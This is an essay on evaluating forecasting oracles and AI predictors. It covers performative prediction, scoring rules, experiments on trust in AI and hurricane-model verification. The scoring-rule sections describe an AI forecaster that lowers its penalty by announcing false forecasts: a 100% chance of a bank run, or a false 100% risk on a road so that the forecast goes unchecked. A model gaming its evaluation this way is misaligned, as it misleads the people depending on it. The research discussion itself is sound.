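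The reply works for secret forecasts but doesn't help an oracle that must publish. Once the forecast is published, the man doesn't have to calculate the answer, and Lewis and Richardson accept that he can then defy it. On either view, no oracle can be near-perfect when it announces yes-or-no forecasts to people who hear them in time and are able and determined to do the opposite.

Scriven also considered instruments that work for reasons nobody understands. During a trial period, people have no grounds for trusting the readings. Once the trial shows that the instrument is accurate, a contrapredictive person who can see the readings has reason to believe them and can use them to do the opposite of what they predict. In Scriven's words, "The instrument, because it works, now must fail." An oracle could therefore pass a long test on people who ignored it and lose its accuracy once they knew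 the result.

### When several announcements would come true

If people tend to do what they expect others to do, there may be several true announcements. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system announces the probability of a run on a bank. The actual probability is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

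The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so any of these announcements would be true. The table also shows what happens if the system announces certainty.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | True? | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | no | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | yes | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | yes | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | yes | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | no | 0.054 |

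The depositors would much prefer a forecast of 10%, but 10% and 90% get equally good Brier scores. Announcing 100% scores better than either, although it is false and makes a run almost certain. A system that chose its forecasts to get the best score would therefore cause bank runs. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule reliably rewards honesty when forecasts can affect events. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5–10%.

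For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the tester likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly people respond to the forecast. But the rewards become extremely uneven, so a forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this.

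A perfect record of self-fulfilling forecasts is evidence that the forecaster has influence, but not that he has foresight. Suppose depositors trust an oracle so completely that a bank fails whenever it says "run" and survives whenever it says "no run". Its owner could toss a coin for each of 20 banks and be right every time. A guesser would almost certainly fail the earlier test of 20 even-odds questions, but here he is as certain to succeed as a perfect forecaster. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the record gives the depositors no evidence about what the owner knows. Palacio-Vera similarly finds that a public forecast can be correct even if no correct private forecast was possible, when people fully believe the public forecast and imitate what they expect others to do.

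*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a less extreme case, in which economic sociologists found that the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing financial options, became more accurate because traders used it. Some predictions in laboratory experiments have also come true because people adapted to them.

### Performative prediction

In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought these questions into machine learning under the name performative prediction. In their framework, the data depend on which predictive model people are using, whereas standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source. For example, a school may give extra help to the pupils a model predicts will fail, which can change who fails.

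Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways in which such a model can be good. A model is performatively stable if no available alternative would better fit the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if its errors are as small as possible after people have responded to it. In the bank example, announcing 10% is stable because runs then happen 10% of the time, while announcing 100% is optimal under the Brier score. A developer who checks a stable model against current data will find nothing wrong, even if another model would have produced more predictable behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. They call fitting present conditions "learning" and moving people towards more predictable behaviour "steering".

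Developers often retrain a model on the data that followed its last use. The 2020 paper proved that this leads to a stable model if people's responses are weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss function. In the example of earthquake deaths, each retraining would replace the announced probability with the actual probability that followed it. If the first announcement were 90%, the next four would be 18%, 76%, 30% and 66%, each a fifth closer to 50% than the one before. If each 10 points announced changed the risk by more than 10 points, the swings would grow instead. Even with shrinking swings, the announcements would take 17 rounds to come within a point of 50%. A navigation service could complete 17 rounds in a few weeks, but a city that has an earthquake every 27 years would need more than four centuries.

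That theorem also requires smooth responses, but a school that helps every pupil below a cut-off changes its response abruptly at that point. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes this requirement by letting the forecaster randomize, which is also how an uninformed forecaster could pass the calibration test. In Perdomo's example, an event is one percentage point more likely than announced if the announcement is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is above 50%, so no single announcement is true. But if the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between 50% and a very slightly higher figure, the errors cancel out, and the forecaster passes every test that treats nearly equal probabilities alike.

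These forecasts are almost useless. The event happens half the time and the forecaster always says about 50%, which gives a Brier penalty of 0.25, the highest for any fixed announcement in this example. If he announced 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the penalty would be 0.01. Someone who saw only the data would conclude that the event was as unpredictable as a coin toss and that the forecaster had described it perfectly. Perdomo's result shows, against Morgenstern, that calibrated public forecasts are always possible, but it also makes calibration even weaker evidence of skill here than in weather forecasting.

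*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* criticizes this approach for treating the influence of predictions as a technical problem to be solved by finding an equilibrium, and recommends that institutions stay continuously involved instead. For someone judging an oracle, the two approaches don't conflict, because an institution would still have to know what effects the announcements were having before it could correct them.

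### The prevented disaster

A successful warning of harm can look the same as a false alarm. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed in forty days. The inhabitants repent, God spares them, and Jonah is angry that his prophecy has failed. Similarly, if an oracle predicts thousands of deaths on 14 March and everyone leaves because of the warning, nobody dies, and the forecast looks wrong if it is judged only by the number of deaths.

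Suppose an oracle gives 100 warnings of deaths, all of which would come true if people ignored them. If people act on 80 and prevent those deaths, the oracle's record shows 20 successes and 80 apparent false alarms. Each prevented death makes the oracle look less accurate, so people may stop responding to its warnings, as in Roulston and Smith's model of a public that loses patience with false alarms.

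The correct inference from an absence of deaths depends on how well the protection works. If evacuation always works, no one dies whether the warning was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the absence of deaths is no evidence either way. If evacuation fails 5% of the time and a false warning is almost never followed by deaths, the probability of no deaths is 95% if the warning was true and nearly 100% if it was false. The odds that it was true should then fall by about a twentieth. Treating the warning as refuted is a large mistake. Counting every averted disaster as a success is another, because a fraud could then get a perfect record by warning people who always take precautions.

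### Forecasting the hazard and the harm separately

The simplest remedy is to forecast the hazard separately from the harm it may do. If the oracle forecasts an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more on 14 March, seismometers will show whether it happened, even if everyone has left the city. Evaluators can then count true and false alarms as usual.

However, the inhabitants want to know what the earthquake will do to them. A near-perfect record on magnitudes is not evidence that the oracle can predict which buildings will collapse, so the inhabitants need another source for the loss L in the cost-loss calculation. Some harms, such as bank runs, have no separate hazard to forecast. The closest equivalent is whether the bank's borrowers will repay their loans, but depositors can start a run even when the loans are sound.

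### Forecasts that depend on what people do

The oracle could instead state what will happen under each course of action, for instance that 5,000 people will die if everyone stays and none if everyone leaves. This is the most useful kind of forecast for decisions, and acting on it doesn't make it false. But people can check only the part that applies to what they did. If they always leave, all the oracle's forecasts about staying could be wrong without its record showing an error.

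Oesterheld and colleagues note that experts scored by a proper scoring rule may also have a reason to mispredict if their forecasts determine the decision. Suppose a city has two roads out, and the chance that someone will die is 30% on the north road and 95% on the south road. The lowest possible average Brier penalty is 0.21 for the north road but only 0.0475 for the south road, where the outcome is more predictable. An oracle minimizing its penalty could falsely announce a 100% risk on the north road and truthfully announce 95% on the south. The inhabitants would take the south road, so nobody would discover that the north road forecast was false.

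One proposed solution is to choose partly at random. Suppose the inhabitants take the road with the higher stated risk one time in 100, and the tester weights each forecast by the inverse of the probability of choosing the road it describes. The oracle's expected penalty then no longer depends on which road it makes people prefer, so lying doesn't reduce it. But one group in every 100 has to take the road that looks more dangerous, and collecting the 2,995 tests that the rule of three requires for that road would take about 300,000 evacuations.

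### Sealing some forecasts at random

A third remedy is to hide a small, randomly chosen share of the forecasts until after the event. Rubi and Johannes discuss this in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* as a way to train AI systems that only answer questions. Developers score and train the system only on the hidden forecasts, so it learns to predict what would happen if nobody heard its answer. People can still read and act on the other forecasts. If everyone leaves after reading a forecast of 5,000 deaths, developers don't count the absence of deaths as an error, because the forecast described what would have happened without a warning.

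The commitments described earlier can prove afterwards what the hidden forecasts were. Someone other than the owner must choose at random which forecasts to hide, or the owner could publish all the forecasts he expects to fulfil themselves and hide only the others. If 1% are hidden, collecting 2,995 hidden forecasts requires about 300,000 in total, which takes 300 days at 1,000 forecasts a day but over 800 years at one a day.

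The secret can also leak. Rubi and Johannes point out that people who need an answer may ask again in different words, and one of those answers may not be hidden. A second oracle can cause the same problem. If two companies each have an oracle that forecasts semiconductor prices, each oracle can ignore the effect of its own forecast but must allow for the effect of the other's. The oracles then adjust to each other and may settle on the same self-fulfilling price.

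The most serious problem with hiding disaster warnings is ethical. If each true warning would save 1,000 lives, hiding one in 100 would cause an average of ten deaths for every warning the oracle makes, among people who never agreed to take part in the test. Collecting 2,995 correct hidden warnings would mean about three million deaths. A tester could hide only forecasts of harmless events, such as earthquakes too weak to hurt anyone, but would then need a reason to think the oracle predicts dangerous events equally well.

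The ethical argument can favor sealing a forecast of a bank run, because the warning itself may cause the run. In the newspaper example, if silence had the same effect as announcing 10%, publishing the equally true forecast of 90% would make a run nine times as likely. Depositors as a group would be safer if the newspaper withheld that forecast, though each of them would want to read it before the others did.

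## Experiments on when people believe a predictor

People may ignore a predictor that has an excellent record, or believe one that has no record. Psychologists and economists have run experiments to look for both mistakes, usually by giving people a predictor with little or no evidence that it works and observing how they bet, what they choose or how they rate its predictions.

### An AI predictor with no record

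Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four online studies with 1,305 participants. Most of the studies were based on Newcomb's problem, with small amounts of real money. One box always held $1, and the other held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that the second box held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take only that box. They didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was. There was no real prediction, and in the first study the program put $3 in the box for everyone.

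A comparison group faced the same boxes but believed that a random picker wheel had decided what went into the second one. In this group, 26 of 100 people took one box and gave up the certain dollar, compared with 41 of 100 in the AI group. The second study, with 601 people, found a larger difference: 15% took one box when a random generator had filled the second box, and 42–45% did when they thought an AI had. Some participants in the AI group first had a conversation with GPT-4.1, which had no detectable effect on their choices. GPT-4.1 asked about an expensive thing they had bought, their attitude to luck and whether they would regret a lost bet, then ended by claiming to know what they would do.

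In the third study, 303 people read short stories with the same structure. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the reader a job, and has made the offer only if it predicted that the reader would not interview elsewhere. A second, equally attractive company then invites the reader to interview. Declining can't affect the first company's decision, but more people declined this kind of opportunity when the story included a prediction.

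| Study | Predictor | Share who gave up the extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random wheel | 26% |
| 1 | AI | 41% |
| 2 | Random generator | 15% |
| 2 | AI, no conversation | 45% |
| 2 | AI, after a conversation | 42% |
| 3 (stories) | None | 11% |
| 3 (stories) | AI | 27% |
| 3 (stories) | Human expert | 37% |

Across the first two studies, the AI multiplied the odds of taking one box by 3.39, but the share of people who did so rose by a smaller factor. In the first study, 41% took one box with the AI and 26% with the wheel, so the odds doubled while the share rose by about half. Naito and Shirado write that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That figure is probably too high, because some people took one box even when nobody claimed to have predicted anything. The difference between the groups, which was 15 percentage points in the first study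 and about 28 in the second, is a better estimate of the AI's effect.

The researchers calculate that one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, depending on what the AI predicts. If it always predicts one box, people who take both get $4 and the others get $3. If it always predicts two, people who take both get $1 and the others get nothing. About 43% of the AI group took one box, so the average loss is about 43 cents in either case, which is 10.7% of $4 or 42.9% of $1. One-boxing reduced earnings in these studies only because the predictor was fake. With a predictor that was nearly always right, one-boxers would get about $3 and two-boxers about $1.

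### What participants believed

In the second study, participants also estimated how often the predictor would match their choice if they played 100 times. The average estimate was about 50 for the random generator and 62 or 63 for the AI. Participants therefore credited the AI with some skill at predicting their own choices, although nobody had given them any evidence of it.

But this belief can't explain their choices on its own. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected payoff only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, compared with just over half the time in the original problem. At 62% accuracy, even a follower of evidential decision theory would take both boxes, expecting $2.14 rather than $1.86 from one. Some participants' estimates were no doubt above two-thirds, but one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy.

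Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they saw their final choice as tied to the choice they had expected to make. Someone who thinks "the AI knows what I'm like, and I will act as I usually do" may take one box, while someone equally impressed by the AI who thinks the final choice is still open may take both. Each person chose only once, so the researchers couldn't measure this tendency in individuals. They estimated it for whole groups, using a model that mixed evidential and causal reasoning. The mixed model fitted the choices slightly better than evidential reasoning alone, and both fitted better than causal reasoning alone.

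Participants' written explanations suggest that some were confused. One expected the AI to predict the choice with the guaranteed dollar, and so took the other option. If the AI did predict that, the box was empty and the participant got nothing. But all participants had passed a comprehension test, so misunderstanding the rules can't be the whole explanation. People who knew more about AI were also more likely to take one box.

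Shafir and Tversky reported a similar experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Their predictor was a fictitious computer program that worked from a database of earlier choices, and they told participants how accurate it was. Of 40 people, 26 (65%) took one box, well above the 43% in the newer studies. The stated accuracy may be the reason, but people's experience of computers also changed a great deal in the three decades between the experiments. With only 40 participants, the true share could be anywhere between 50% and 80%.

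Shafir and Tversky attributed the result to "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if a choice could influence something already settled without really believing that it can. They had found a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by competing, whatever the other does. Players cooperated more often when they did not know the other's choice than when they knew it. Neal thinks this effect may distort intuitions about Newcomb's problem. If uncertainty by itself inclines people towards one box, their choices may not reveal what they think of the predictor. He hopes that describing in detail how the predictor works will reduce the effect.

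The random generator in Naito and Shirado's second study partly answers this worry, because people in that group were just as uncertain about what was in the box, yet few took only that box. However, participants in the AI group were also uncertain about how the AI made its predictions. Their situation also didn't meet two of Neal's conditions, because they didn't know the predictor's accuracy, and a program that always predicts one box is right about everyone who takes one and wrong about everyone who takes both. These studies are therefore better evidence about what people assume of an AI than about how they would respond to a predictor they had good reason to trust.

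### Five rounds with the same predictor

In the fourth study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw after each round what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. The share who took one box stayed about the same in the first group. It fell in the second group, but 30.6% still took one box in the last round. This was twice the 15.3% the researchers had found with the random generator, and they conclude that the AI's influence persisted despite repeated failures.

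The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. An AI that always predicts two boxes fails only when someone takes one, so the people who took one box in the last round may have seen it predict correctly in earlier rounds. The comparison figure came from different people, who had chosen only once. Neal also stipulates that nobody should face the problem more than once, because people might choose so as to influence future predictions. Participants in this study had a reason to do that. Someone who took one box and found it empty might take one again in the hope that the AI would learn and put $3 in it next time. Participants didn't know that the AI never learned.

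The AI's average accuracy nevertheless rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, because some people who had found the box empty started to take both, which made the AI's fixed prediction correct. Someone who saw only the results might have concluded that the AI was learning to predict its subjects. Instead, the prediction helped cause the behavior it predicted, as in the example of the bank and its depositors. Participants' own estimates of the AI's accuracy hardly changed over the five rounds and averaged 57.6%, which happened to be close to the actual figure.

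### Paying for predictions of coin flips

In a laboratory counterpart to the stockbroker's contradictory letters, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Yohanes Riyanto reported in 2015 that people would pay for predictions of a fair coin after seeing a few correct ones. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, repeated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore and tested whether disclosure would correct the mistake.

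Each student began with 300 points and bet on five coin flips. A winning bet paid double. To rule out tricks, the students usually supplied the coins themselves, and a different volunteer flipped each time in front of everyone. Five numbered envelopes were taped to each desk, each containing a prediction for one flip. A student could pay 10 points (about 15 US cents) to open an envelope before betting, or open it for free after the flip. The researchers had put "heads" in half of the first envelopes and "tails" in the other half, then split each half the same way for the next round, and so on. As a result, 178 students saw two correct predictions in a row, 85 saw three and 44 saw four.

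The researchers showed some students a diagram of how they had divided up the predictions, and told the rest nothing about where the predictions came from. They also asked some students to pay for the predictions in the usual way, and others to donate the same amount to a charity, CARE International, instead.

| Group | Bought after two correct | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying, not told the method | 22% | 27% | 36% |
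| Paying, told the method | – | 12% | 16% |
| Donating, not told the method | 40% | 68% | 90% |
| Donating, told the method | 28% | 32% | 46% |

The last column includes only 44 people, or about 11 per group, so the 90% represents roughly ten students. The figures after three correct predictions are more reliable. Among students who paid, three correct predictions raised the probability of buying the next one by 18 percentage points if they didn't know the method, and had practically no effect if they did.

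Buying a prediction can be less foolish than it sounds. Four correct predictions have a 1 in 16 chance of happening by luck, so they favour a perfect predictor over a guesser by 16 to 1. For a student who plans to bet 100 points, buying a prediction for 10 points breaks even if it has a 55% chance of being right. After four successes, 55% is the correct estimate for someone who initially thought there was a 1 in 145 chance that the envelopes were always right, perhaps because of some trick, and that otherwise they were right only by luck. That initial estimate is far too high for a coin from another student's pocket, but the mistake is as much in the initial estimate as in the reaction to the streak.

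Students who learn how the researchers divided the predictions no longer have even this excuse, because some students were bound to receive four correct ones. The woman with ten correct letters from the stockbroker needs the same information, and the experiment suggests that people use it well when they have it. Knowing that coins are random was not enough, since students in the 2015 experiment who did well on a statistics test were just as likely to pay as those who did badly.

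The donations complicate this conclusion, because even among students who knew the method, three correct predictions raised the probability of donating for the next one by 23.5 percentage points. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that students saw giving as a kind of investment in karma that would keep their luck going. Ordinary generosity may explain why people donated at all, but not why they donated more after a streak. Across all the groups, students who had bought or donated for a prediction also bet about 27% more in the third round and 40% more in the fifth. An oracle's owner who gave the proceeds to charity might therefore keep some customers even after being exposed as a fraud.

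### The same record from an AI, a person or dice

People may also interpret streaks differently depending on where the predictions come from. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed all participants the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and asked after each sequence whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. One group believed the sequences were an AI's predictions of share prices, another that they were a human forecaster's, and a third that they were rolls of dice, where a roll counted as a success if it beat a hidden number that stayed the same throughout the sequence. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810, leaving out the fastest and slowest.

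The researchers measured how strongly people reacted to past success by comparing each sequence with its mirror image, in which every success became a failure. People who thought they were judging a human were 61 percentage points more likely to count on the next outcome when most of the previous ones had been successes. The figure was 56 points for the AI and 30 for the dice. A simple comparison of the groups found no significant difference between the AI and the human, but a regression using every individual answer did find one, so the gap is uncertain. Herold and colleagues conclude that people treat AI as "quasi-human".

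The order of the successes mattered too, but mainly for dice. When most of the successes came late in the sequence, people in the dice group became about 14 points less likely to count on another, as if a failure were due. In the AI and human groups, the average change was close to zero.

The weak reaction to dice was a mistake. A sequence with many successes suggests that the hidden number is low, which makes another success more likely. If the six possible numbers are equally common, someone who has seen six successes in eight rolls should expect another with a probability of about 70%, and someone who has seen two should expect one with a probability of about 30%. The order makes no difference. But a forecaster who has only five days of share prices is unlikely to do much better than a coin, so six successes out of eight are mostly luck. People drew the strongest conclusions from success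 where they had reason to be sceptical, and the weakest where it was good evidence. They seem to have considered whether the source could have skill, but not how much its skill could vary.

### Flattering predictions and horoscopes

Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, asked whether people believe an AI's predictions for the same reasons others believe in horoscopes. Their 238 participants answered questions about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. Each then received fictitious predictions about their future as an investor, supposedly based on their star sign, their personality test and an AI's analysis of their play. Half the participants received favourable predictions and the other half unfavourable ones.

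On a scale from 1 to 7, the typical participant who received good news rated the validity of the AI's prediction at 5.1. Ratings for the personality test were about the same, and those for astrology were 0.66 points lower. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about belief in the paranormal rated the AI's prediction about 0.4 points higher. A combined measure of how well people did on reasoning puzzles and how much they said they enjoyed thinking made no clear difference.

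Part of the link between belief in AI and belief in astrology may come from how people fill in questionnaires, since anyone who habitually gives high ratings will give them to both. The study can't show that belief in astrology causes belief in AI. It does show that a vague trust in predictions of all kinds can produce fairly high ratings for an AI that has made no predictions.

The strongest effect relevant to warnings was that bad news lowered the validity rating by 1.19 points, to just below the middle of the scale. The rating fell for all three sources. Lee and colleagues studied forecasts of personal investments, so the result may not carry over to natural disasters. If it does, the inhabitants of the city would find it easier to believe an oracle when it told them they were safe than when it told them to leave, even though its record was the same.

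### Too little trust

People also reject predictors that are better than they are. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the preference for human forecasters over more accurate algorithms "algorithm aversion". According to a summary of the work by Herold and colleagues, people were especially likely to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Later researchers found the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", when people considered the task objective or the algorithm clearly competent.

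With a near-perfect oracle, the danger is that people will overreact to a rare error. By Laplace's rule, one error in 1,000 forecasts lowers the chance that the next will be right only from about 99.9% to 99.8%. People who then abandon the oracle for a much less accurate human are making the mistake that Dietvorst and colleagues described, unless they had trusted the oracle only because it had never been wrong.

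Newer evidence does not suggest a general dislike of AI. After judging the 24 sequences, Herold's participants learned how well they had done and could choose whether an AI or a human would provide their last sequence. Of those who had seen only human forecasts, 75% to 88% chose the AI. Of those who had already seen the AI's forecasts, 65% chose it again if the experiment had steered them towards good results, and 47% if it had steered them towards bad ones. Participants did not react significantly differently to bad results with an AI than with a human. However, the feedback was about participants' own guesses, so the experiment does not directly repeat the 2015 work.

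The timing of advice may matter as much as its source. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2023) used clips from the British television show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each choose to "split" or "steal" a prize that averaged over £13,000. They talk first, and nearly everyone promises to split, but 46% steal. People who watched the conversations could barely tell who would steal. If one contestant who stole and one who split are picked at random, viewers' predictions rank the one who stole as more likely to steal 54% of the time, compared with 71% for an algorithm that used faces, voices and words.

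The researchers then gave viewers the algorithm's advice on the clips where it was most confident. On such clips it was right 74% of the time, while viewers on their own were right 51–53% of the time. Viewers who saw the advice before a clip relied on it heavily and became more accurate. Those who saw it afterwards relied on it much less, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. Both groups considered the algorithm equally accurate, but the second group had become more confident in themselves after forming their own view.

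The city's inhabitants will usually be like the viewers who got the advice too late, because they have lived there for years and already have an opinion about how safe it is. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy recommend giving people algorithmic advice as early as possible. This makes sense once someone has established that the algorithm is better, but before that, early advice would increase trust in a bad oracle as much as in a good one.

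Hearing a prediction about oneself can also provoke resistance. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) trained an AI to predict how much people would give away in a dictator game, where one player decides how to divide a sum with another. Players who saw a prediction of their own choice gave less than players who didn't. The largest drop came when players learned that another person had deliberately withheld the prediction from them. The researchers had expected that people might react against a perceived loss of freedom. The effect is much weaker than in Scriven's contrapredictive man, who always does the opposite of what is predicted, but it suggests that an accurate forecast of someone's behaviour can become less accurate once that person hears it.

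### Why being persuaded is weak evidence

An oracle that can talk may be able to persuade people without a track record. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political positions they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them to prepare for an average of eight hours. In written conversations, the debaters shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

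People usually take a convincing argument as a sign that its conclusion is true. The strength of that sign depends on how much more often the speaker convinces people when right than when wrong. Suppose a plain-spoken geologist convinces half of her listeners when she is right about an earthquake and a tenth of them when she is wrong. Her success in convincing a listener then favours the earthquake by 5 to 1. If a brilliant speaker convinces 95% of listeners when he is right and 90% when he is wrong, his success favours the earthquake by only 1.06 to 1. If the odds of an earthquake on 14 March were 1 to 9,999 beforehand, his success raises them only to about 1 to 9,500, however certain the listener feels.

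So the better a speaker is at arguing for any position, the less a listener can infer from being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues' result doesn't establish that AI argues equally well for true and false claims, because people rarely agree on whether a political position is true, and a shift in attitudes towards one doesn't measure accuracy. But listeners who can't rule out that an AI would have been just as persuasive about the opposite conclusion should give little weight to having been persuaded.

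The facts in an argument can still be good evidence if listeners check them. If the AI claims that the ground near the city has risen by 20 centimetres since January, someone can go and measure it. Checking protects people from invented facts, but not from selected ones. An AI that knows 100 true things about the fault and mentions only the ten alarming ones will pass every check. The inhabitants could ask a second AI to argue that no earthquake is coming, and check its facts too. Goldman's worry about debates would remain, because the better debater might win even when it is wrong.

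A forecaster that has thousands of verified forecasts but doesn't explain them therefore deserves more trust than one that gives eloquent explanations but has no verified forecasts. The experiments suggest that many people would instead choose the one with eloquent explanations.

### How far the experiments apply to a near-perfect oracle

None of the predictors in these experiments was near-perfect, and several were not predicting anything. Naito and Shirado think an AI with proven accuracy might have a stronger and more lasting influence, but their results can't show whether it would.

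The records were also short. Students in the coin experiment saw at most four predictions before the last bet, and Herold's participants saw eight outcomes at a time, with at most six successes. Telling a 99.9% oracle from a 99% one takes hundreds of correct forecasts. These experiments can show that people read too much into four successes, but not whether they would read too little into 3,000, or whether anyone would treat 99% and 99.9% differently when deciding whether to leave home.

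Most of the participants were students or internet volunteers, and they had little to lose. The largest bonus in the Newcomb studies was $4. If their savings were at stake, people who gave up a dollar because of an AI predictor might be more careful, or they might be more inclined to follow any source that claimed to know the future. The stakes in the dictator game and the television clips were also very different from those in an evacuation, and the participants who watched contestants play for £13,000 were not playing for the money themselves.

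In a longer experiment, a participant could check 3,000 forecasts in a little over eight hours, at ten seconds each. The researchers could make the predictor near-perfect by using events whose outcomes they already knew, such as old horse races or the weather in a distant town on some past date. But participants who suspected this would have no reason to think that the predictor could foresee anything. To give them a good reason, the researchers would need a predictor that could forecast events whose outcomes nobody yet knew, and they would have to wait for those events to happen.

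## What public warnings show

Unlike the participants in those experiments, people who hear a public warning may have to leave home or stop work, and may die if they ignore it. Researchers can study how these people respond but can't control what they hear.

### Tornado warnings that are usually wrong

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. A warning usually means only a short time in a basement or an inner room, but the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimate that the time Americans lose by sheltering is worth $1.3–2.6 billion a year.

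In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter investigated whether false alarms also lead to more deaths and injuries. The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, varies across the country. Using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, they estimated how deaths and injuries depended on the local ratio, controlling for other influences such as the strength of the tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, depending on the area and period used to calculate the ratio.

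The effect is large, but the study measured casualties, not how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. For example, a place far from the nearest radar might get both more false alarms and later warnings.

Surveys asking people how they respond to warnings have given mixed results. In one, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although they didn't perceive the warnings there as less accurate. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people would take protective action. People generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take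 shelter, perhaps because people who pay close attention to warnings notice more of the false ones.

Surveys rely on what people say they do, so they can't disprove the casualty figures, but they make it less clear why casualties rise. If people don't know how often local warnings are wrong, the ratio can't affect them through a deliberate judgement of the forecaster's record, but it could affect them through habit, as when a family stops going to the basement after several wasted trips. The surveys also suggest that many people respond to warnings that are wrong most of the time, which is reasonable when taking shelter requires little effort and a tornado can kill.

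Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence before issuing a warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have done this and, as a result, miss more tornadoes and give people less time. Simmons told the newspaper that fewer false alarms could justify the missed tornadoes and shorter notice. However, his 2009 paper with Sutter had estimated that the lives saved by fewer false alarms would roughly equal those lost to poorer detection.

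### How AI models earned a place in hurricane forecasting

The National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and wind speed of each Atlantic and eastern Pacific storm every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares every forecast with a reconstruction of what the storm did. It also calculates the errors of CLIPER5, a simple model that uses the storm's current motion and the usual behavior of past storms, but no other information about the current atmosphere. If CLIPER5's errors are unusually small, the season's storms were probably easy to forecast. When the Center compares several models, it uses only the forecasts that all of them made, so that missing forecasts for difficult storms can't make a model look better.

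AI models entered this system in 2025. They learn patterns from decades of past weather instead of solving equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, as conventional models do. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many countries fund, tested its own AI model for 18 months, according to Igini. It began running the model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including tropical storm tracks (ECMWF, 2025).

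The Hurricane Center worked with Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports tests of the laboratory's model on storms from 2023 and 2024. The model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were on average 140 km closer to the true position than those of the leading physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The company also published more than two years of the model's predictions for past storms so that others could check them. A team led by Kate Musgrave at Colorado State University found the model at least comparable to the best existing ones, but wanted to see whether live forecasts would confirm this.

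*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average track errors for the 2025 season in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

| Region and time ahead | Forecasts compared | Official forecast | DeepMind model | CLIPER5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2 days | 135 | 49 | 41 | 191 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 169 | 173 | 429 |
| Eastern Pacific, 2 days | 116 | 41 | 39 | 149 |
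| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 112 | 87 | 404 |

The official report calls the model's short-range advantage in the Atlantic slight, although the model's average error at two days was 16% smaller than that of the official forecasts. The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors. The 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic come from at most 11 storms, since the model wasn't available for the first two.

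Results from 2026 strengthened the case. By 6 September the model was beating the official five-day track forecasts by as much as 30%, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The Atlantic provided little further evidence on strong storms because it had only one hurricane all season, according to WSB Radio's *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014*, while the eastern Pacific had ten.

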